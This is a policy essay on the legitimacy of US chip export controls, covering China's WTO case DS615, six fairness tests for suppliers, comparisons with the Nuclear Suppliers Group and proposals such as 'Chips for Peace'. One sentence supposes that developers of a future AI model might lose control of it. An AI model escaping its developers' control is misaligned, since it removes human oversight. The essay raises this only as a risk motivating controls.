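China opened the case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Besides the two main claims, China alleged that Washington had told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the rule requiring them. China also brought claims under the agreements on services, investment and patents. It has amended the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025.

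A WTO complaint starts with consultations between the two governments. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, which the other side can delay only briefly. The United States agreed to consult but maintained that the WTO could not review the matter. It let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia.

As far as the public record shows, China has never taken the dispute to a panel. Jaffe found in 2026 that it had not, and the US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. The case has therefore produced no ruling on the chip controls, so China can't cite it as proof that they are illegal.

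One reason for China to hold back is that it could gain nothing from winning, because WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is outstanding and the Appellate Body has no members to hear one. The WTO reported that all seven seats were vacant in 2022. The United States has blocked every attempt to fill them, and Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* says it has been doing so for six years. American officials say that the proposals to restart appointments ignore their concerns about how the system works. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter*, published within days of China's filing, predicted that Washington could cancel out any ruling by appealing.

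The United States has since done this in other cases. It appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023, and they have had no legal effect. In early 2026 it appealed a ruling in China's case against American clean-energy tax credits, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles; US appeals tax* (2026), a WTO news item reposted by EIN Presswire. Without an adopted ruling, the winner can't get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

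The lack of appeal judges can't be China's only reason for not pursuing the chip case to a ruling, because it did pursue the tax-credit case to one. It may also fear a panel ruling that security licences breach Article XI unless the exception covers them, which would apply equally to Chinese licences for rare earths. As a third party in the Russian case, China had argued that panels may review security claims but should use "extreme caution".

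### Which claims could succeed?

China's claim under Article XI is strong at first sight. Its claim under Article I fits the text nearly as well, but the Article I claim has no precedent behind it. The outcome would depend on the security exception, and neither side can be confident of winning on that point. For now, China cannot get a binding ruling against the United States. The claims based on the weapons treaties and on a general right to technology are weak, and would be even if the Appellate Body were working.

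The controls of American allies are easier to test legally. China, Japan and the European Union all belong to an interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration. EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods* describes the arrangement as open to disputes between any of its participants, so a Chinese case against the Dutch or Japanese rules could reach a final decision. DS615 names only the United States, which has not joined the arrangement.

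The five countries in the November 2026 rule might have a better case than China. They are WTO members too, and Article I prohibits a licence requirement for Brazil that doesn't apply to, say, Norway, unless an exception covers it. To rely on one, Washington would have to connect trade with Brazil to the supply of China's army. Article I would be less useful against the exemption for American-owned buyers, because the article compares destinations, and an American-owned buyer and a locally owned one may be in the same city. But Brazil could cite that exemption as a sign that the rule also serves a trade interest.

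Brazilian officials have said they might contest the rule. The United States could appeal a defeat to the empty Appellate Body, as it has done before. But a 2022 Brazilian law lets the government retaliate after winning before a panel if the other side's appeal can't be heard.

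## What would it mean to hold a chokepoint as a responsibility rather than a privilege?

The law leaves chip suppliers a great deal of freedom, but a government can stay within its legal rights and still treat other people badly. Much of the complaint from excluded states is about how suppliers use that freedom.

A privilege here means a freedom that its holder may use at will, without owing anybody a reason. A responsibility is a power held for a stated purpose, and its holder owes duties to the people it affects and must answer to somebody for how they use it. The same control can be either one. A man who owns a house may leave it empty out of spite, but a trustee who manages that house for an orphan must use it for the child's benefit, and a court can remove a trustee who doesn't.

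American law has long recognised this distinction for domestic chokepoints. In the 1870s, much of the grain travelling from the Midwest to the east coast passed through fourteen Chicago elevators, run by nine firms that agreed their prices with one another. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the Supreme Court let the firms keep their elevators but allowed the state to cap their prices. It reasoned that owners who stand in the "gateway of commerce" and take a toll from everyone have given the public an interest in what they do.

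Illinois had a legislature and courts to enforce that duty. No comparable body has authority over the countries that control chips, so it is less clear what their responsibility would consist of or who could enforce it.

### What gives a supplier the right to set rules?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate." An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Ruling here means making rules and penalizing those who break them.

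They were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, not national licensing offices. But an American rule that threatens a Brazilian data centre with penalties fits their description of ruling quite well, and their standard can extend to it.

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards of legitimacy. They don't think an institution needs the consent of every state, because that would give tyrannies a veto, or that it needs to be a global democracy, since no worldwide electorate exists. They think the ongoing consent of democratic states is normally necessary but not sufficient, because democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to disregard foreigners. Excluded states therefore can't claim that the chip controls are illegitimate merely because China never agreed to them, and the approval of a dozen friendly democracies isn't enough for suppliers to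 claim that the controls are legitimate.

Instead of these standards, they ask whether an institution avoids serious injustice, delivers benefits that no feasible alternative would, and acts in line with its professed aims. They also require that outsiders have enough information to check all this and contest the aims themselves. They treat these criteria as matters of degree, so an institution that does better on them has a stronger claim.

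They say accountability has three parts: a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and somebody who can penalize the institution if it doesn't. It also matters who can impose the penalty. They point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors rather than to the people its loans affect. The chip controls have a similar problem, because American officials answer to Congress, where Malaysia has no representatives.

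Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues set out to study hegemony but noticed that others routinely expect a hegemon to bear special responsibilities for solving global problems, according to the preface of *Special Responsibilities* (2012). They argue that military and economic strength gives a state usable influence only when other states accept the role it claims. They also argue that such responsibilities should go to whoever can do most for the people most vulnerable to a cross-border risk.

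Stephen Walt, a realist who reviewed the book, replied that few great powers behave this way and that cooperation is most likely when the powerful think it serves their own narrow interest. The two views partly agree in the case of chips, because Washington needs Dutch licensing officers and Malaysian customs inspectors to make its controls work, and so has a selfish reason to care whether their governments accept its role.

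Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, asks how the Non-Proliferation Treaty could win such wide support when it lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. She answers that international rules can be unequal as long as the inequality has a principled basis. The treaty's basis was a bargain that the inequality would be temporary. Once other states conclude that the inequality is permanent, she argues, the arrangement looks like plain self-interest and loses its legitimacy.

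### Six tests for a supplier

None of these works contains a checklist for chip suppliers, but together they suggest six tests:

1. Limits tied to the harm. The supplier restricts what could cause the harm that it names, and little else. Otherwise its conduct no longer matches its professed aim.
2. Criteria of conduct. The supplier decides by what buyers do, so that an excluded party can change the outcome. Tannenwald defines fairness as treating like cases alike.
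3. Reasons and review. The supplier gives reasons that outsiders can check, and somebody other than the official who refused a licence can overturn the refusal.
4. A voice for those affected. The people who bear the costs of a rule can contest it before the supplier settles it. A voice need not be a veto.
5. Access for safe uses. The supplier lets harmless uses go ahead and doesn't leave buyers without an alternative.
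6. The same standard for the supplier. The supplier accepts at home the limits that it imposes abroad for the same danger.

The access test is the easiest to overstate. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The United States isn't obliged to equip Malawi with chips merely because American companies design the best ones. But a supplier that also closes off the alternatives takes on some responsibility for what buyers are supposed to use instead, as Washington did for countries without an American licence when it warned the world against Huawei's processors.

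The table applies the tests to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and to the chip controls as they stood in early December 2026.

| Test | NSG | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Limits tied to the harm | Mostly: the rules concern weapons | Partly: they also protect a technological lead |
| Criteria of conduct | Mostly, apart from India's exemption | Hardly for China, partly for the five countries |
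| Reasons and review | Weak: public guidelines, unpublished refusals | Partly: public rules, no independent review |
| A voice for those affected | Weak: briefings but no vote | Weak: allies negotiate, others may comment |
| Access for safe uses | Mostly, but not to enrichment plants | Mostly, except for China |
| The same standard for the supplier | No: five members keep nuclear weapons | No: the rules do not cover sales at home |

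The NSG does better on the first two rows but worse on reasons and review. It decides in private. In *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, Batool describes how, without official information, Indian and Pakistani media trade claims of imminent admission to the group and threatened vetoes. Batool, who works at an Islamabad institute, wants the group to judge applicants by transparent technical criteria. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, which gives buyers good reason to suspect a fault even if they don't know what it is.

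BIS publishes its rules with an explanation and usually invites comments, a procedure that Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting for global institutions. The procedure is much less useful when a rule takes effect before people can comment, as the November rule did. An exporter can also appeal against a refused licence, but the appeal goes to another official in the same department, and Congress has exempted export licensing from most review by the courts.

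Nuclear suppliers can cite more than reactor sales as evidence that they provide access to nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a programme that helps states use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and water management, and Maletta and colleagues count 25 American agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation, covering 49 countries. These agreements also serve American foreign and economic policy, but they can still benefit the other countries. France, itself a supplier, argued in 2004 that the right to nuclear technology covers only non-sensitive items, and that the group should check whether its rules on those items were too strict. That comes close to the access test, since it would let a supplier be strict about enrichment if it is relaxed about non-sensitive items. No international body helps states use computing in the way the IAEA helps them use nuclear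 medicine.

### What the same standard would mean at home

If the danger is the Chinese army, it makes sense for chip controls to stop at the American border, since nobody defends that army's right to rent data centres in the United States. But supporters of the controls often also argue that advanced AI is dangerous in itself, because a future model might help somebody make a pathogen or its developers might lose control of it.

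The dangers of advanced AI do not depend on which country develops it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) notes that the leading developers of the most capable models and the largest cloud providers are American companies. A supplier country that controlled chips because of those dangers would therefore have to start with its domestic customers. It might, for example, let Nvidia sell a very large cluster to an American laboratory only if the laboratory met the same security and testing conditions as a foreign buyer.

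The United States briefly had a weak version of this. An executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold works out at:

10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 chips

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for a data centre abroad once Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 758 H100s. A foreign operator with Chinese tenants therefore has to ask permission at roughly one sixty-seventh of the size at which an American owner had to send in a report under the order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. California passed a law later that year requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make chip purchases conditional on either.

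American officials can defend the gap by saying that they fear China's army more than they fear an American laboratory. That position is coherent, but it means they can't also justify the low threshold by citing the general risks of AI, because a model that could help make a pathogen is no safer if it was trained in the United States.

This test is also more informative than the others because a supplier gives up little by publishing its reasons but would lose money and possibly part of its lead by limiting its own companies. A government that accepted those losses would be much harder to accuse of using safety as a pretext.

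### Is duty a politer word for hierarchy?

Critics of the nuclear powers have reason to distrust the language of responsibility, which they have heard before. In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and nearly six decades later all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The political scientist Doyle (2013) observed that they chose to keep their arsenals and concentrated on stopping others from getting any. Walt argues more generally that talk of special responsibilities sometimes serves to exempt a great power from rules that weaker states must follow.

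Tannenwald explains how the pledge weakened. The nuclear powers agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament at one review conference, but the United States and others refused to acknowledge those steps at a later one. The IAEA inspects states without nuclear weapons, and the Security Council can act against them, but no institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one.

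Meanwhile, the suppliers also asked states without nuclear weapons to give up enriching uranium. To those states, the "haves" seemed to be denying others the means they had used themselves. South Korea, a close American ally, resented being asked to give up something Japan was allowed to do. Its largest newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Walt suspects that Washington and Moscow made their cuts partly to save money and stabilise their relations, and both have continued to modernise their remaining arsenals.

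Some conservatives think none of this matters, because states decide whether to build a bomb on security grounds and complaints about fairness are a cynical excuse. The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* remarks that people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms far more than they have about other technologies that a few powers held first. Tannenwald replies that many of the complaints come from states that have no interest in a bomb. She concedes that the treaty has survived decades of such complaints, but argues that the cost shows up in these states' refusal to accept stricter inspections or to care much about Iran. She acknowledges that security and economic interests also play a part in those refusals, so it is hard to say how much of the cost comes from the broken promise. Still, a supplier that needs other states' help could lose some of it even if the regime never collapses.

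The nuclear record is a strong argument against relying on a promise, but a weaker one against the idea of responsibility. The nuclear powers' pledge to disarm was hard to enforce because it had no date, inspector or penalty, while the other members' obligations had both inspectors and a penalty. A chip supplier that wanted to avoid repeating this would accept limits on itself on the same day it imposed them on others, and let the same people check both.

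Holding a chokepoint as a responsibility would also mean saying when the control ends. Tannenwald writes that the date for ending an inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". The chip controls have no such date and no published condition under which China could expect them to lapse. BIS could let each rule expire after, say, three years unless it published fresh evidence that the danger remained. The hierarchy would survive because the United States would still decide, but it would have to justify the controls regularly.

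### Can a rival be the guardian?

China will not accept the United States as a trustee of the world's computing power, however well American officials behave, because a trustee is supposed to have no stake in the outcome and Washington has an enormous one. If China held the chokepoint, the United States would not accept it as a trustee either.

The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) avoided this problem because they included the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other, but both sold nuclear technology and feared its spread, so they jointly restricted third countries and neither acted as the other's guardian. In advanced chips, only one of the two rivals holds the main chokepoints, and the restrictions target the other.

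So if legitimacy means acceptance by China, the objection succeeds, but normative legitimacy is less demanding here. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a state waging one objected. China's objection to the chip controls is harder to dismiss, since nobody has shown that most Chinese buyers have done anything wrong. But the example shows that legitimacy doesn't require the target's consent. On this view, the United States owes China limits tied to a real danger, honest reasons, and some account of what would change the decision.

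Other countries are a more realistic audience. Brazil and Malaysia need only judge whether US rules treat them tolerably, even if they don't regard the United States as neutral, and the tests on conduct, review and voice matter most for that judgment. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, notes that the vast majority of states have no direct part in the international discussion. It considers effectiveness the best argument for involving them, because bad actors can move to, or hide in, whichever country the rules leave out. The same argument applies to chip controls, since smugglers also exploit countries outside the rules.

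### Would accountability weaken a control that works?

Suppliers worry that openness helps the wrong people. If a government publishes its reason for refusing a licence, a smuggler can learn which front company officials have identified. Australia also warned the United Nations that forced openness would lead to less shared intelligence and more refusals. Buchanan and Keohane accept part of this, citing research that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, which makes a breakdown more likely. They still favour a strong presumption of openness that a good reason can rebut, because the public can correct the effects of too much information but can't respond to decisions it never hears about.

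Much of what the tests require would give smugglers no useful information. BIS could publish how many licences it refuses for each country, how long decisions take and which general grounds it relies on. The NSG could do the same for its members.

Individual cases are harder, but UN sanctions offer a precedent for reviewing them without publishing the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 essay mentions the Security Council's sanctions blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. In 2008, the European Union's highest court annulled the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson for its al-Qaida list, who can see some confidential material and interview the person concerned. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless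 the whole sanctions committee disagrees or a member refers it to the Security Council. An export office could give a security-cleared reviewer similar powers when it refuses a buyer.

Some of the loss would be real, because a reviewer will occasionally release a chip that ends up in a weapons laboratory, and consultation gives buyers time to stockpile before a rule takes effect. BIS might reasonably keep the power to act first in an emergency and hear objections within a fixed period afterwards. The objection also assumes that the present controls work well, which outsiders can't judge while the figures are secret.

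### Proposals that pair control with access

Several writers have tried to design chip controls that give excluded states something in return. The fullest proposal is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after the speech in which President Eisenhower offered the world civilian nuclear technology in 1953. It consists of three commitments:

- Members regulate the most advanced AI at home, under common standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risks.
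- The states that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- Members use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the rest of the agreement.

The domestic commitment passes the test that the present controls most clearly fail, because American laboratories would face the standard first. The proposal also ties its limits to the harm, since a model without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement. Membership depends on conduct and is open to most states willing to follow the rules. On access, O'Keefe lists subsidised use of advanced models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash, and he wants the recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. He also suggests procedures to restrain unilateral action by the more powerful members.

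The proposal is weaker on review. Experts from a central organisation and other members would assess each state's compliance, but a state that the suppliers keep out would have no appeal. The proposal also leaves open whether China could join, and by its own account, a Chinese chip industry built outside the scheme would seriously weaken it. O'Keefe also sees a risk that governments could go easy on their own leading companies, and that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips.

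That last risk makes the form of sharing important. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes sharing resources, access and profits. A country that receives chips can keep using them after a quarrel, which is why it wants them and why a supplier hesitates. Access to a model that runs in an American data centre is safer for the supplier, who can switch it off. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that controls based on computing power already push poorer countries into this kind of dependence, and calls the result "enforced technological underdevelopment". Sharing profits avoids both problems but gives the recipient no technology. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI so that countries that only rent computing power share in the revenue. Such a tax would meet none of the tests about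 control, because it would not change who decides where chips go.

Some critics want much more than this. Participants in a workshop described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) complained of "monopoly by design" and hoped that governments would ensure unlimited access to technology. A supplier that provided unlimited access would give up its responsibility to prevent harm along with its privilege.

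Other proposals widen access without making it a duty. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping tiers of countries, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage for deals with states that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. Many buyers would benefit, but their access would depend on being useful to the United States, and a later administration could decide that they weren't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines an American-led project whose members could all use the resulting model. For outsiders, the paper offers a moral case and a comparison with the biodiversity treaties, under which countries that provide genetic resources receive a share of the benefits. Developers train their models on text and images from around the world, so outsiders could claim a share in return for what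 they supplied.

Certification does best on the test of conduct. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed international organisation that would certify states that meet common standards. To qualify, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. If supplier states also needed certification, the scheme would hold them to the same standards as other states.

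Aviation already has something like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets safety standards, and American officials assess whether each country's regulator meets them. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines can't add routes to the United States. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, all now on the five-country chip list, have each failed this assessment, corrected the problems and regained their rating. These countries had a say in the standards and could find out what to fix, and the UN agency audits the United States as well. A similar system for chips would be harder to run, because inspectors can't easily see what a data centre is computing, whereas they can examine an airline's maintenance records.

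*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making exports conditional on safety, with verification built into the chips under a multilateral standard. A supplier could then judge a buyer by what its chips do, and a careful Malaysian operator would no longer be penalised for weaknesses in Malaysian customs. For this proposal to pass the last test, chips sold in California would need the same device. It would also give whoever controls the device more power than any export office has now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers centralised control of computing a major risk of authoritarian control, so independent review would matter even more.

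*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for states to reach an international consensus on managing chips and computing power, to achieve "equitable and controllable access." This plan would give excluded states more say than any of the others. It would also require the kind of agreement between buyers and sellers that the IAEA's committee on nuclear supply failed to reach in seven years.

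Enforcement against the main supplier is the hardest part of all these designs. Under O'Keefe's plan, a state that breaks the rules risks expulsion and the loss of advanced chips. That would be a severe penalty for Kenya but a minor one for the United States, because American companies design the chips. Only the other holders of chokepoints, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, could impose a comparably severe penalty on the United States, and all three rely on American military power for their security.

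## Did criticism fall when suppliers changed their message, rules or membership?

The six tests describe how a supplier should behave, but they don't show whether excluded states would complain less if it met them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) provides some evidence. Over about thirty years, it has explained itself more, adjusted a rule that some governments disliked, and admitted several former critics. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because the NSG often made them at the same time and for reasons that had little to do with its reputation.

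### Explaining the rules to outsiders

The NSG has a practical reason to care what outsiders think of it, because a government that regards it as a cartel is less likely to copy its rules. *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs 2016) cites one member's estimate that 110 countries could supply the dual-use goods on the group's list, and that more than half were outside the group. A buyer whom the members refuse can try those countries instead. Admitting them all would make consensus even harder to reach, so Reitmann argues that the group should persuade them to follow its guidelines without joining.

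The group began explaining itself in public after treaty members called for more transparency in 1995. It held seminars on export controls in Vienna in 1997 and New York in 1999, and a "transparency seminar" in New York in 2009. Its chairs also visit individual countries. According to Maletta and colleagues, the group occasionally ran outreach events for several countries at once until 2014, and was trying to revive them a decade later.

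The NSG now presents itself as a provider of public goods, meaning things that anyone can use without leaving less for others. It publishes its control lists, updates them every year and explains each change. A small customs service could not follow developments in centrifuge technology by itself, so a free and current list saves it much work. In 2015 the chair reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists and that 15 of the group's outreach partners had fully aligned their systems with its guidelines.

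The lists do little for a government that wants to buy an enrichment plant, though, and the non-aligned complaint is mostly about buying.

Recent chairs have tried to address that complaint more directly. As chairs, Argentina and Brazil spoke of balancing security against the effect of controls on other countries' technological and industrial development. SIPRI reported in 2024 that their South African successor had promised "special consideration for the needs of developing states" in technology transfers.

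The effort has been rather half-hearted. Reitmann describes the group's main public document as 12 pages of clunky prose that hardly changes from one edition to the next. In 2023 he suggested that the group publish the agenda of its annual meeting and the statements governments make there, which would at least show outsiders that members disagree. A handful of members had resisted similar proposals before. Since 2022, members have several times failed to agree even on the short public statement that normally follows the meeting.

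### Did the explanations persuade anyone?

Support for China's resolutions on peaceful uses rose from 78 votes in 2021 to 105 in 2024, while the chairs were talking about development. The United States was widening its chip controls in those years and China was lobbying for votes, so the rise does not show that the chairs' message failed. Support might have risen further without it.

The Non-Aligned Movement's language on nuclear trade restrictions did not soften after the three seminars, and broad chip controls cannot explain this because they did not exist yet. *Nuclear Politics of Denial* (Pretorius 2013) quotes a declaration from the movement's 1995 summit in Cartagena, two years before the first seminar, in which leaders objected to "ad-hoc export control regimes" in nuclear trade. In 2010, after the seminars, the movement's treaty members told the review conference that "undue restrictions"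 on developing countries should be removed. But the suppliers had meanwhile exempted India and started negotiating a stricter rule on enrichment, and better explanations could hardly have made up for those decisions with a government that disliked them.

Six countries outside the group have formally declared that they follow its guidelines: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Maletta and colleagues record that Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the Emirates voted for all three of China's resolutions, while India abstained each time. A government can evidently apply the suppliers' rules at home and still object to how suppliers treat it. It may adopt the rules because exporters are more willing to sell to a country that has them, or because it fears smuggling through its own ports.

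That may be enough to prevent the spread of weapons. A Namibian customs officer can stop a suspicious shipment whether or not the foreign ministry likes the NSG. SIPRI worries that resentment could eventually make governments less willing to adopt the lists, but in late 2024 it saw few signs that the resolutions had affected the regimes' work.

### The 2011 rule on enrichment

The NSG's original guidelines asked members only to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Early in 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had been running a black market in centrifuge technology. President Bush then proposed that suppliers refuse to sell these plants to any state that didn't already have a full-scale, working plant. That would have made the division between states with and without the technology permanent, however well those without it behaved.

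Most members rejected the idea. The United States pressed for it for four years before accepting a list of criteria instead. One proposed criterion required the buyer to have an additional protocol, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected.

Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a protocol. According to Pretorius, Brazilian officials argued that the nuclear powers were disarming too slowly, that Brazil's constitution and treaties already ruled out a bomb, and that the protocol was a form of industrial espionage. She also mentions a less public reason that may apply to both countries: the protocol's declarations could expose what they had done in secret before the 1990s.

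Argentina and Brazil had set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had joined the system under a four-party agreement. A 2008 draft of the NSG rule therefore accepted a regional arrangement in place of the protocol if it served "the same objective". Only ABACC and its European counterpart could qualify, and the European one already had a protocol, so in practice the clause was for Argentina and Brazil. The claim that ABACC served the same objective was doubtful, because it was not designed to look for undeclared activities.

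South Africa was now alone in objecting and came under pressure to give way. Abdul Minty, its representative, told Pretorius in 2011 that his government objected to the exception, not to the protocol itself. The South Africans thought it hypocritical to ask every other buyer for a protocol while excusing two of the group's own members. The members rewrote the text and adopted it in June 2011.

The versions differed in what they would have meant for Egypt, which had comprehensive safeguards but no protocol:

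| Version | Main condition for buying an enrichment plant | Effect on Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | Safeguards, with suppliers showing "restraint" | Could ask |
| American proposal, 2004 | A full-scale plant already in operation | Excluded |
| Draft, 2008 | A protocol, or an equivalent regional arrangement | Excluded unless it signed a protocol |
| Rule, 2011 | A protocol or, "pending this", suitable safeguards such as an approved regional arrangement | Could qualify in theory |

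Brazil reads the final wording as accepting ABACC for as long as Brazil and Argentina want. American officials read "pending this" as a sign that members would keep the matter under review. Each government could therefore tell its public that it had won.

The South African changes made the exception look less like a favour to two members. Pretorius points out that Egypt and South Africa could in principle set up a similar inspection system and ask the IAEA's board to approve it. But they would have to build the system first, and specialists doubt that any supplier would then sell them a plant. Egypt refuses the protocol because it won't take on further non-proliferation commitments until other governments deal with Israel's nuclear weapons.

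The compromise satisfied the governments that could have blocked the rule. Egypt, which had no vote, was still objecting in 2022, and so was the non-aligned bloc in 2026. The rule shows that objectors inside the group can change its terms, which is a good argument for giving outsiders some say. But it is poor evidence that changing terms reduces criticism, because the change did little for critics outside the group.

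Like developing countries, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain and Switzerland worried about the stricter terms, whether because of their nuclear industries or their rights under the treaty. One proposal was for suppliers to deliver enrichment plants as "black boxes", which the buyer could run but not copy. Canada, Spain and Switzerland feared that this would stop their companies from improving the technology. Their complaint was commercial, but it was similar to a developing country's objection to permanent dependence on a supplier.

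### A duty for every state

The Khan affair also led to a much broader rule, UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Adopted in April 2004, it legally obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and smugglers and to have some form of export controls on related materials.

The Council asked states for "appropriate" controls and did not tell them to use the NSG's list, but many governments outside the group found it easiest to copy an existing list. Some of the 79 national lists that the NSG's chair counted in 2015 may therefore be due more to the Council's order than to the group's outreach.

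Non-aligned states had been asking for universal rules, but many objected to this one because of who had written it. The Security Council normally gives binding orders about a particular crisis. This time, its fifteen members were making general law for all 191 UN members, most of whom would have expected to negotiate a treaty and decide whether to ratify it. India told the Council that it would not accept outside standards on matters that belonged to its own parliament. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, questioned whether a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should oversee non-proliferation.

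The resolution's sponsors argued that existing treaties barely covered private smugglers and that negotiating a new one would take years. They also consulted other governments and held an open debate before the vote, which gave other states more opportunity to comment than the NSG's founders gave anyone in 1975. The Council, including Pakistan and other non-aligned members, adopted the text unanimously.

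Non-aligned papers usually combine two demands: that the rules apply to everyone, and that more governments take part in making them. Resolution 1540 met much of the first demand, since suppliers have to control their exports too, but it did not meet the second, because only a few governments had a vote on it. It also put a new duty on states without nuclear weapons and did nothing to speed up disarmament, so it was unlikely to persuade governments that already thought the treaty's bargain one-sided.

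### Critics who became members

The idea of admitting critics to the NSG dates from its founding. Hibbs reports that some founders wanted to include suppliers from outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show developing countries that the group was not a cartel. Others warned that this would change the group's character.

If membership persuaded critics, one would expect them to stop supporting resolutions that complain about the regimes. The table shows how five states voted in the UN General Assembly:

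| State | Position in the NSG | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Member since 1995 | For | For |
| China | Member since 2004 | For | For |
| Brazil | Member since 1996 | Abstained | For |
| Argentina | Member since 1994 | Abstained | Against |
| India | Outside, exempt since 2008 | Abstained | Abstained |

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia, which are also members, voted in favour both times, and Mexico abstained. Only Argentina moved in the direction the suppliers would have hoped for.

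South Africa built and dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined. It presented itself as a bridge between states with and without nuclear technology, and Pretorius writes that it needs to be able to justify any departure from non-aligned positions to the rest of the movement. Its resistance to the protocol condition is the best evidence in this record of a member acting on principle, because South Africa had signed its own protocol in 2002 and the condition would not have blocked any of its purchases.

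South Africa had commercial interests in the wider dispute. In 2007 it declined to join an American-led fuel partnership because it wanted to enrich its uranium at home rather than export it raw and buy it back refined. It also had a grievance about paying for other people's security. It converted the SAFARI-1 reactor, one of the world's main sources of medical isotopes, to run on uranium unsuitable for weapons, and then developed a way to make the isotopes from such uranium too. That raised production costs by about 20%, and its main competitors had not done the same when Pretorius wrote. Membership gave South Africa influence over the rules but did not remove its reasons to complain.

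Argentina and Brazil both ended secret nuclear programmes, joined the group within two years of each other, refused the protocol and benefited from the same exception. But their votes moved in opposite directions in 2024, which is hard to explain by their experience as members.

Their foreign policies are a more likely reason. Argentina's President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, had aligned the country closely with Washington, while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was strengthening Brazil's ties with China and other developing countries. The text's softer wording may also have mattered to Brazil. SIPRI notes that Brazil was then the outgoing chair of both the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime. It evidently saw no contradiction between holding these posts and supporting a resolution that criticised how regimes work.

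China's record is harder to interpret. Just before it joined the group in 2004, it signed a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and it later claimed that older agreements also covered two more reactors there. Other members disputed this but couldn't stop the sales. China has a veto in the group, as every member does, and has used it against India, yet it leads criticism of the regimes in the General Assembly.

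One reading is that China accepts controls that it helps to write and objects to those aimed at it. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that affected states should have a say, and we cannot tell which from China's conduct. Joining the group gave China a stake in keeping it going, and SIPRI found no sign that the UN campaign had made China less willing to take part in the group's work.

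### India's exemption and application

No state has changed its position towards the NSG as much as India. Hibbs notes that India opposed multilateral controls on nuclear trade as a matter of policy until recently.

In July 2005 the United States promised to work to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection, accept an Additional Protocol for them, follow the NSG's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The NSG granted India an exemption allowing the trade in September 2008. India's commitments about its conduct were real, but the group did not offer the same bargain to Pakistan or Israel.

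In 2010 the United States announced that it would support India's admission to all four supplier regimes. India has since joined all of them except the NSG. It applied to the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later.

China blocked India's admission that year. According to Batool's *Player or pawn?* (2023), China wants the members to agree on criteria for every applicant outside the treaty before they discuss individual countries. Pakistan also wants common criteria. India wants the group to judge each applicant on merit, an approach Batool considers too subjective to be fair. The argument for common criteria is sound, even though Pakistan and China both have an interest in frustrating a rival.

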